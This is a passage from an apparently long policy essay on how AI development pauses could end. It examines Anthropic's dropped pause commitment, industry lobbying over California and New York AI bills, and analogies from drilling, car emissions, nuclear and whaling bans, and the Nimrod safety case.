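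Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to announce the change before it needed to use it, but he objects that other people had relied on the promise. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". Some told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't make Anthropic's systems robust against state-backed hackers. In an earlier online argument, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had dismissed a critic who said the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, and that Anthropic could always have moved them.

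Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, admits that he and many colleagues made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and calls this poor judgment. Karnofsky agrees that the critics may be partly right, but says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what and who made important decisions because of those promises.

This kind of promise is easy to make because the developer benefits before it has to do anything difficult. According to Mowshowitz, many people worried about AI saw the policy as a compromise, under which Anthropic could continue for now because it would stop later if it had to. Anthropic could gain trust and recruit safety researchers as soon as it made the promise, but would not have to act on it until a model reached the threshold. A gatekeeper who lets a developer restart in exchange for a promise to solve alignment later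 would face the same problem, because the developer would already have its new model by the time it had to keep the promise.

However, few of the critics wanted Anthropic to stop just because its policy required it. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks a pause on those grounds would have looked like self-sabotage. He would rather Anthropic stopped developing more capable models and campaigned for everyone to pause. A LessWrong commenter, I.M.J. McInnis, argues that although Anthropic said there was too little political will for strong regulation, its own leaders had helped to keep that will weak by disparaging the idea of a pause. Williams and Freund also think that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for laws that bind everyone.

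### Unreachable or unenforced?

Nobody could enforce the promise Anthropic dropped. Anthropic wrote the policy, judged whether it had complied, and could change the text whenever its board agreed. This may help explain why it dropped the promise, along with the fact that nobody could keep it. Anthropic had the same control over the promises it kept, so they can be roughly compared with the one it dropped.

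| Promise | Did the company know how to keep it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards for models that could help novices make weapons | Yes | Kept, after Anthropic narrowed the security standard |
| Anthropic: a written case on misalignment once models could do a junior researcher's job | Largely; it wrote similar reports | Dropped as a commitment in version 3.0 |
| Anthropic: a pause if stronger safeguards were not ready | It could pause, but not build the safeguards in time | Dropped in version 3.0 |
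| OpenAI: treating persuasion as a category of severe risk | Yes | Dropped in 2025 |
| OpenAI: a halt at the Critical level until it specified safeguards | Yes, for cybersecurity | Some work paused while OpenAI tightened its rules |

The two promises that led to the most safety work were ones the companies knew how to keep. This supports the claim that achievable conditions hold up better, even when no one enforces them.

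But companies also dropped promises they could have kept. OpenAI knew how to test whether its models were dangerously persuasive, but it stopped treating persuasion as a tracked risk because it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. That definition starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and investigations. Fortune describes a shift from mandatory testing for risks such as disinformation to voluntary consideration. The change may have been a sensible choice of priorities.

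The table has no row for a target that was both unreachable and enforced, because no AI company has yet faced one. We therefore can't infer from Anthropic's experience what a developer would do if it had to stay paused until it solved alignment and couldn't change that condition. The experience does suggest that a company should not be responsible for enforcing its own aspirational criterion. Mowshowitz argues that only public anger enforced the old policy, and the anger in 2026 didn't lead Anthropic to restore the promise.

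Laws can now punish a company for ignoring its own safety rules, but they don't stop it from choosing easier ones. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic has a separate document for meeting its legal duties, and OpenAI (2026) published one in May that covers the California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

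Anthropic's later actions complicate both explanations. As far as outsiders know, the old promise never made the company pause. But within a year of dropping it, Anthropic voluntarily paused some of its training and then delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Mowshowitz had said in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that significantly hurt its own interests. It is debatable whether six weeks counts as extended, but Anthropic evidently didn't need a binding promise to stop for a short time.

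### Lobbying against rules that companies could meet

Developers can't rewrite laws themselves, so they lobby the officials who can. The best-known example is the lobbying over California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill from State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

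Companies already knew how to do most of what the bill required, and it did not require them to solve alignment. Writing plans and hiring auditors are routine, and several developers had published their own safety policies. The duty to prevent disasters was less certain, because a court would have had to decide what counted as reasonable care.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it anyway. In a letter to Wiener in August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate these risks and that the bill would slow innovation. Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, supported it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models even though smaller ones could also be dangerous.

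In July, Anthropic asked for major amendments to the bill, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Legislators adopted many of them and also replaced a requirement to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care", which is easier to meet. In August, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Making the rule more achievable seems to have won Anthropic over, or at least softened its opposition, but it didn't persuade OpenAI, Google or Meta.

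Developers have also backed rules. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was already doing much of what the law required. Karnofsky says this is typical, because legislators find it much easier to require what AI companies already do. Even so, technology trade groups opposed the bill, and OpenAI urged Newsom to treat companies that followed comparable federal or European rules as complying with California's.

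A state can also offer developers legal protection in return for accepting oversight. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney originally wrote it in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers' safety practices. A certified developer would have had a legal defence if sued over harm its model caused. A paused developer might welcome a similar arrangement, since it would gain this protection as well as permission to restart. But it would also have a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

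OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. These totals show how much the companies care about influencing government, but not which rules they care about most, because federal disclosures list the issues lobbied on in each period but don't break down spending by bill.

Political campaigns have attracted much more money. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes what it considers excessive state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, over fifty times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2024. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave personally. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a bill on frontier AI safety.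 Meta set up its own committees. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

The RAISE Act's requirements were mostly achievable too. The version New York's legislature passed required safety plans and incident reports, and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

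So companies may lobby against achievable criteria as well as aspirational ones. In the simple model of a paused company, lobbying beats safety work when it achieves more per dollar, which can happen when a rule is expensive to meet or politicians seem willing to drop it. Real companies can do both. OpenAI sought to influence California's legislation and then prepared to comply with the law that passed. Its 2024 lobbying budget would have paid for only a handful of senior researchers, so spending that money on lobbying can't have held back much safety work. Lobbying would do more damage by weakening the rule, because the company would then have less reason to do the safety work.

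An aspirational criterion could still produce more lobbying than any of these laws did. The companies that opposed SB 1047 were free to train models while they argued against it. A company under an indefinite pause would have far more to gain from changing the rule, and couldn't resume training by hiring auditors.

### Threats to leave

Leaving is the most discussed of these responses, but there is the least evidence that companies do it. In May 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the law but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI had also been lobbying EU officials to change the draft, according to documents that Time magazine obtained. Later that year it opened its first EU office, in Dublin, and it now publishes a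 document explaining how it follows the EU's rules.

Altman said OpenAI might leave if it were *unable* to comply, so his remark fits the idea that companies look for an exit when a rule seems impossible. But OpenAI was also trying to change the draft, and a threat to leave is useful in a negotiation even if nobody means to carry it out.

In its letter on SB 1047, OpenAI made a softer version of the same argument, warning that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener replied that leaving wouldn't help, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California because opposition there might block the company's planned restructuring. OpenAI denied planning to leave. The following month, the state's attorney general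 accepted the restructuring and announced that the company would stay.

Companies have withheld products, which is easier than moving a laboratory. In 2024 Meta kept its new models that could process images out of the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in March 2023 after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The authority then published requirements for OpenAI to explain how it used personal data, let people object, and ask users to confirm their age. OpenAI made the first changes and brought ChatGPT back within a month. This was a small case about privacy, but it is one of the few in which a regulator stopped an AI company's service and set an achievable condition for restarting it, and the company met the condition instead of abandoning the country.

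There is no well-documented case of a leading developer moving its training to another country to escape a safety rule. This is weak evidence that developers would stay put during a pause, because they have had little reason to move. Laws such as the EU's AI Act apply to companies that sell in the places they cover, so a company can't avoid them by training its models elsewhere. But a developer could escape a national ban on training by training abroad, unless the government also controlled what its companies did overseas or banned the resulting models at home.

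Chinese companies have already shown that AI training can move to another country. US export controls make it hard for them to buy the best AI chips, so some train their models abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. They carried 80 terabytes of training data to a data centre where their company had rented servers with Nvidia chips. In November, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were also training models in Southeast Asia.

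These companies were trying to get chips, not to avoid safety work, and no amount of safety work would have lifted the export controls. Like a developer under an aspirational criterion, they had no known way to satisfy the rule at home. Their solution worked because data centres abroad had the chips and were allowed to rent them out. A worldwide system for tracking chips would have to close that gap.

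## How pauses in other industries ended, or did not

No government has yet made AI developers stop training until they meet a condition, but governments have stopped oil companies, electricity utilities and whalers on similar terms. Some of those firms knew how to meet the condition and some didn't. This section also covers a law that gave carmakers a deadline and a safety case that failed to prevent a plane crash. These are well-known cases, not a representative sample, so they can suggest how a pause might go but not how likely each outcome is.

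### Drilling resumes in the Gulf of Mexico

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, and oil began pouring from BP's Macondo well. On May 28, US Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended most new deepwater drilling for six months. This stopped work on 33 rigs, according to IADC's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*. Wells already producing could continue, so the oil companies still had income.

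Businesses that served the rigs sued, and in June a federal court blocked the suspension. Salazar issued a new one on July 12. It would end on November 30, or earlier if three problems were under control, according to *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), a report by several federal agencies. The problems were unsafe drilling, the industry's inability to contain a blowout (an uncontrolled release from a well), and a shortage of spill equipment while BP was using so much of it. The standard, "an acceptable margin of safety", was vague. But Salazar also set up a process to gather evidence that could help identify more exact conditions, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Secretary Salazar Issues New Suspensions to Guide Safe Pause on Deepwater Drilling*.

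He lifted the suspension on October 12, seven weeks early. His memo, the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*, cites new rules on well design and blowout preventers, the devices that seal a well in an emergency. It also cites major oil companies' commitment to invest $1 billion in a containment system. The third problem had mostly gone away by itself, because BP had killed the well in September and needed less equipment.

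Before restarting, operators still had to show that they had enforceable commitments for containment equipment, and their chief executives had to certify that their companies had followed all the rules. The regulator, BOEMRE, approved the first permit on February 28, 2011 (BOEMRE, 2011), so in practice the pause lasted about nine months.

ENR's *Feds Approve First Deepwater Permit Since Deepwater Horizon Blowout* reports that the permit went to Noble Energy, which had arranged to use a containment device owned by another company, Helix. ExxonMobil, Shell, ConocoPhillips and Chevron had formed a joint company to provide a second system, and 11 days before the permit was issued, that company announced the system was ready. Sharing equipment dealt with the free-rider problem because no company had to pay for a whole system alone, and one that hadn't helped build a system could pay to use it.

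The companies also had a strong financial reason to act. The federal agencies estimated that a large deepwater rig cost about $720,000 a day to lease and run, and assumed that half of this was for the lease, which operators had to keep paying. Six idle months would therefore cost about $66 million per rig, or about $2.2 billion for 33 rigs. A $1 billion containment system that let all the rigs restart six months sooner would save about twice what it cost.

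By September 10, only 5 of 46 rigs had left the Gulf, though many people had predicted that most would. Companies kept most of their crews because skilled workers would be expensive to replace, and gave some workers maintenance and upgrading work. But the companies said they were only waiting to see what happened and could not keep waiting through a longer moratorium.

More rigs left after the suspension ended, because permits were slow. Greenspan (2011), in *Deepwater Drillers Slowly Move Rigs Away From Gulf*, reported that companies were sending some to Brazil and West Africa. *Idle Gulf Coast Drilling Rigs*, a later International Business Times article, reported that 20 of 56 had left, though it started from a different total. Companies seem to have stayed while they expected to restart soon. An achievable criterion may therefore stop keeping developers in place if approval is slow after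 they meet it.

Drilling in the Gulf of Mexico eventually recovered. The Gulf had 41 active offshore rigs in January 2010, 19 that June and 57 in December 2014, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. Oil companies had good reason to return because the oil was still there, but an AI developer that had moved its staff and data centres abroad might not have a similar reason to come back.

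### Whether the safety work lasted

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, thought Salazar had lifted the suspension too soon. In the group's *Feds Lift Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), its director said drilling should wait until investigators knew what had caused the disaster. Salazar's new rules addressed the suspected causes. Relying on suspected causes can be reasonable if engineers can list the likely ones and fix them all. It is less reasonable with a misaligned AI model, because the real cause may not be on the list.

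Much of the safety work did last. The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) praises the creation of a dedicated safety regulator, mandatory safety management systems, and new companies that can cap deepwater wells. It also finds serious gaps. The regulator had direct authority only over operators, although contractors did at least 80% of the offshore work. Some companies took safety much more seriously than others, and the industry's data were still too poor to measure the overall risk of a disaster.

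The rules have also changed with each administration. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* (2026) describes a stricter rule in 2016, a weaker one in 2019, a revision in 2023, and a proposal in February 2026 to relax some requirements again. The 2019 change followed reports that officials had already granted 1,700 waivers.

In July 2026 the Interior Department merged the safety regulator with the bureau that leases drilling sites, two functions it had separated after the spill. Its order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, says that the safety rules remain in force and attributes the disaster mainly to companies' failures rather than to how the old agency was organized. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that former investigators fear the merger could weaken oversight.

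Companies took about nine months to meet the conditions for restarting, but the government has spent the years since deciding how much of the resulting system to keep. The same could happen after a pause in AI development. A gatekeeper that wants safeguards to last would need rules that still apply after the restart and some way to stop a later government from weakening them.

### A deadline for cleaner cars

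Drillers could mostly rely on existing technology, but the 1970 amendments to the US Clean Air Act required much more of carmakers. New cars had to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 1975 and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976, according to a U.S. Senate hearing. *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson, 2016) treats this as technology-forcing regulation, which demands more than existing technology can deliver.

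The law set a deadline rather than a pause. Carmakers could keep selling their existing designs until then, which earned them money while they worked on the problem or argued for more time.

Automakers said the targets in the 1970 Clean Air Act were impossible to meet. Lee Iacocca, then an executive at Ford, warned that year that the bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles". Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970* collects this and similar predictions. Four years later, General Motors introduced the catalytic converter, which turns exhaust gases into less harmful ones, according to EBSCO's *Automakers Introduce the Catalytic Converter*.

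Nobody could have fitted a working catalytic converter to every car in 1970, but Eugene Houdry had invented a version of the device in the 1950s. Its main weakness was that lead in petrol ruined it, and the Environmental Protection Agency helped by requiring larger petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel from 1974. The target was therefore closer to "ambitious but achievable" than to aspirational. Alignment researchers don't have a comparable device with one known weakness.

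While their engineers worked on converters, carmakers asked for delays. The law let the EPA postpone the 1975 standards by a year if a company had tried in good faith and the technology wasn't available. The EPA had to decide whether companies couldn't comply or just hadn't tried hard enough, the difficulty Yao modelled. It refused the first requests, but in February 1973 a federal appeals court told it to reconsider. The court was especially worried about the economic damage if the EPA wrongly assumed that companies would be ready. Regulatory hold-up relies on the same pressure. The EPA then granted the one-year delay.

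An oil crisis that began that autumn gave carmakers another argument. In December the Senate debated a further extension of one or two years (Congressional Record). By March 1975 carmakers wanted yet another year from the EPA, according to a *Science* article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1975). The EPA granted it, partly because it feared that the new converters produced sulfuric acid.

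Congress moved the deadlines again in 1977. The original hydrocarbon standard took effect with 1980 models and the carbon monoxide standard with 1981 models, five and six years late. Congress also reduced the required cut in nitrogen oxides from 90% to about 75%.

It is hard to say how carmakers divided their effort between lobbying and engineering, since lobbyists cost far less than factories and a large company can afford both. The delays probably helped carmakers even when the engineering was going well, by letting them introduce the technology more gradually. But none of the delays cancelled the targets, so carmakers still expected to need converters eventually and had a reason to keep developing them.

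Outsiders also made it harder for carmakers to claim that nothing more was possible. In the 1960s California approved exhaust controls from independent suppliers, and carmakers then found that they could meet the state's rule with their own. *Time for a U-Turn* (2017), a critical history of the industry by the Union of Concerned Scientists, covers this episode and the later lobbying for delay. In the early 1970s Honda built an engine that met the 1975 standards without a catalytic converter. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* argues that converters would have developed more slowly if California had not been willing to push carmakers towards tough standards. An AI gatekeeper could similarly learn what is possible from independent laboratories and the leading developers.

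### California's wait for nuclear waste disposal

In 1976 California barred new nuclear power plants until the federal government had approved a "demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste". The law, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 25524.2*, exempts plants that already existed or were being built. For the ban to end, the state's Energy Commission must find that the waste-disposal condition has been met and report this to the legislature. According to the Environmental Law Reporter, the legislature can reject the finding.

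The commission had to report by January 1978 on whether it could make these findings, according to *Pacific Legal Foundation v. State Energy Resources Conservation & Development Commission*. It decided it couldn't. The ban is now 50 years old, and the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Moratoriums 101* notes that the United States still has no permanent site for this waste.

Californian utilities had little reason to respond by researching disposal, because even an excellent method would have needed federal approval. Utilities across the country did help pay for disposal through a federal fee on nuclear power that began in the 1980s, but they paid it because their existing plants produced waste, and would have done so without California's ban. The federal government chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study, then abandoned the project around 2010 after years of state opposition.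 Finland has meanwhile built a deep repository for spent fuel, which suggests that the American obstacle is more political than technical.

The utility PG&E, which had wanted ten nuclear plants along the coast, instead fought the ban all the way to the Supreme Court, according to Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026). It lost in 1983. *Preemption*, an article in the *Natural Resources Journal*, explains that the court saw the ban as a legitimate way for the state to avoid economic uncertainty, not as regulation of radiation safety, which is a federal responsibility.

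The Sierra Club, which supports the ban, counts about half a dozen failed attempts to get around it over the past twenty years, most recently in April 2026. That month the Independent Institute's *Ensuring Power Reliability in California* (2026) made a new case for repeal. The model of a paused company predicts roughly this pattern of attempts to escape a ban when safety work does little to bring a restart closer.

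People who wanted less nuclear power also tried to use the condition against plants that were already running. According to summaries by the California Attorney General, ballot measures proposed in 2011 and 2015 would have made those plants stop producing electricity until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. Neither measure became law, but campaigners could try something similar during an AI pause. If nobody can meet the condition for training new models, applying it to existing models would shut them down too.

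However, the ban may have made little difference to what utilities built. *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (Insurance Journal, 2026) quotes Ralph Cavanagh, who helped negotiate the original agreement to close the state's last nuclear plant, as saying that no power company there has had "the slightest interest" in building another, because of the cost. In the late 1970s, reactor orders also dried up in states without bans. In the earlier model's terms, V was small, so the utilities would have done little to end the ban even if they had known how. Frontier AI companies would be under much more pressure to try to end a pause.

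### Why the whaling ban outlasted its scientific task

The International Whaling Commission, the treaty body that sets limits on whaling, voted 25 to 7 on July 23, 1982 to stop commercial hunting from 1986, according to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*. The Commission did not describe the ban as permanent. By 1990 it was supposed to assess the effects on whale numbers and "consider" setting other catch limits, according to a later Commission press release. Members had therefore set a date for a review but had not agreed on the conditions for hunting to resume.

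Scientists then spent over eight years developing a safer way to set catch limits. Their Revised Management Procedure uses estimates of whale numbers and records of past catches, and allows smaller catches when the estimates are uncertain. The International Whaling Commission accepted it in 1994, but the Commission's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) refers to further steps that members still had to complete. In particular, according to the Commission's *The 'moratorium'*, members had agreed that a system of inspection and observation must be in place before whaling could resume.

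This requirement was sensible, because catch limits don't protect whales if crews ignore them. In the early 1990s, Russian scientists revealed that Soviet fleets had secretly killed about 180,000 more whales than they reported. But some governments opposed commercial whaling in principle and would probably have found a reason to vote against any scheme. A whaling country couldn't easily tell whether another government was being careful or just stalling.

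The scheme was still unfinished in 2006, when Japan and its allies passed a declaration that the moratorium was "no longer necessary", as Kenny reports in *Whaling moratorium threatened*. The vote was 33 to 32, but lifting the ban required a three-quarters majority, or 49 of the 65 votes. Morishita (2013) defends the Japanese position in *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* and argues that whales are not endangered.

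Whaling countries found several ways around the International Whaling Commission's ban on commercial whaling. Norway had formally objected to the ban, so it wasn't bound, and resumed commercial hunting in 1993. Iceland left the Commission in 1992 and later returned with a reservation that let it hunt. According to the *International Whaling Commission Fact Sheet* (2013), Japan began killing whales in the Antarctic in the 1987–88 season under scientific research permits, which critics called a cover for commercial whaling.

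Japan also kept asking the Commission for permission to hunt. In 1994 the Commission voted 14 to 9 against letting coastal communities catch 50 minke whales, and in 2018 it rejected a broader Japanese proposal by 41 to 27. Japan left the treaty in June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. Leaving did restrict Japan in one way, because it stopped hunting in the Antarctic and now hunts in its own waters.

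Developers can learn from this that technical work may not be enough to end a pause. The scientists solved a hard problem and the Commission accepted their answer, but whaling countries were barely closer to getting the ban lifted. AI companies might fear the same outcome if the condition for ending a pause is vague.

### How a safety case became paperwork

Before lifting a pause, a gatekeeper has to decide whether the evidence of safety is good enough. The British armed forces failed badly at this with the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, probably because fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died.

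The Ministry of Defence had paid BAE Systems, a defence company, to write a safety case for the Nimrod in 2004 and 2005, partly to find dangers like this one. The ministry accepted the work as finished, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, but BAE had left over 40% of the hazards "open" and over 30% "unclassified". *The Nimrod Review*, an independent inquiry published in 2009, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

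Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, found that everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his conclusion that writing the safety case had therefore become a "tick-box" exercise. But a long record without a disaster can be weak evidence of safety. A fleet with a 1% chance of a fatal fire each year would still have about a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of going 30 years without one.

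Haddon-Cave also criticized many of the ministry's other safety cases for being too long, using obscure language and burying the main hazards among minor ones. Some came from consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. An official reading one could see that someone had done a lot of work, but not whether the aircraft was safe.

Haddon-Cave didn't want to abolish safety cases. In a 2017 speech to the nuclear industry, he said that building one could be tedious or rewarding, depending on people's attitude (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case could have started by trying to find out how the aircraft might catch fire. An engineer looking at it with that question in mind might well have noticed fuel pipes close to a source of great heat.

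The Nimrod kept flying while its safety case was written, so nobody needed the document to end a pause, and nobody was losing billions of dollars waiting for approval. An AI developer's staff might be more alert to danger than people who had watched an aircraft fly safely for decades. But they would also be writing the document their company needed to restart, and the gatekeeper reviewing it might not understand the system well enough to notice what they had left out.

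### What else differed between the cases

The condition for restarting drilling was achievable and the conditions for ending the nuclear and whaling bans were not, but the cases also differed in other ways that could explain much of why drilling restarted and the bans continued.

| | Drilling | Cars | Nuclear power | Whaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do the required work | Oil companies and contractors | Carmakers, suppliers and fuel companies | Mainly the federal government | Scientists and member governments |
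| Who had to agree | One cabinet secretary | The EPA, with courts and Congress able to intervene | A federal agency, a state commission and the legislature | Three-quarters of voting countries |
| Ease of leaving | Rigs could move, but the oil could not | Hard, without giving up American buyers | Utilities could not move their customers | Countries could object or withdraw |
| Substitutes | Existing wells and imports | None for new cars | Other sources of electricity | Other meat |
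| Did influential parties want a permanent end? | Some, but not the government | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | New permits after nine months | Most targets met, years late | Still in force | Still in force, without some whalers |

Oil companies could do most of the required work themselves, but utilities couldn't. AI developers could face the same problem as the utilities, because some proposed exit conditions depend on people they don't control. For example, a company can improve its security but can't produce a broad scientific consensus alone. A gatekeeper that wants developers to work on safety should therefore set at least some conditions that they can meet themselves.

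The number of people who have to agree also matters. Salazar could lift the drilling suspension as soon as he was satisfied, whereas just over a quarter of the voting countries could keep the whaling ban in place. Requiring wide agreement makes it harder for one lobbyist or government to force an unsafe restart, but it also lets a minority block a safe one without giving a good reason.

Bans are easier to keep when people can live without the activity. Californians got electricity from gas, dams, solar power and neighbouring states, and most people in whaling countries ate other meat. The drilling moratorium caused more immediate hardship, and the federal agencies estimated that it could temporarily eliminate up to 8,000 to 12,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast. If an AI pause let people keep using existing models, they would have a fairly good substitute for new ones, so public pressure to end the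 pause might be weak at first, even if developers were desperate to restart. That pressure would probably grow if people came to believe that newer models could cure diseases or that another country was about to build them.

Leaving the pause was easiest for whaling countries, because the treaty allowed them to object or withdraw. They did so even though whaling was a tiny part of their economies. A country that thought advanced AI would decide its military future would have a much stronger motive to leave, so a treaty with the same options might not restrain it for long.

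Finally, the government that stopped deepwater drilling wanted it to resume, while many supporters of the nuclear and whaling bans didn't want those activities to resume under any conditions. Developers who fear a permanent ban on advanced AI may suspect the same of people who call for a pause. Campaigners who would accept a safe restart could ease this suspicion by not giving a veto over the restart to people whom no evidence would persuade.
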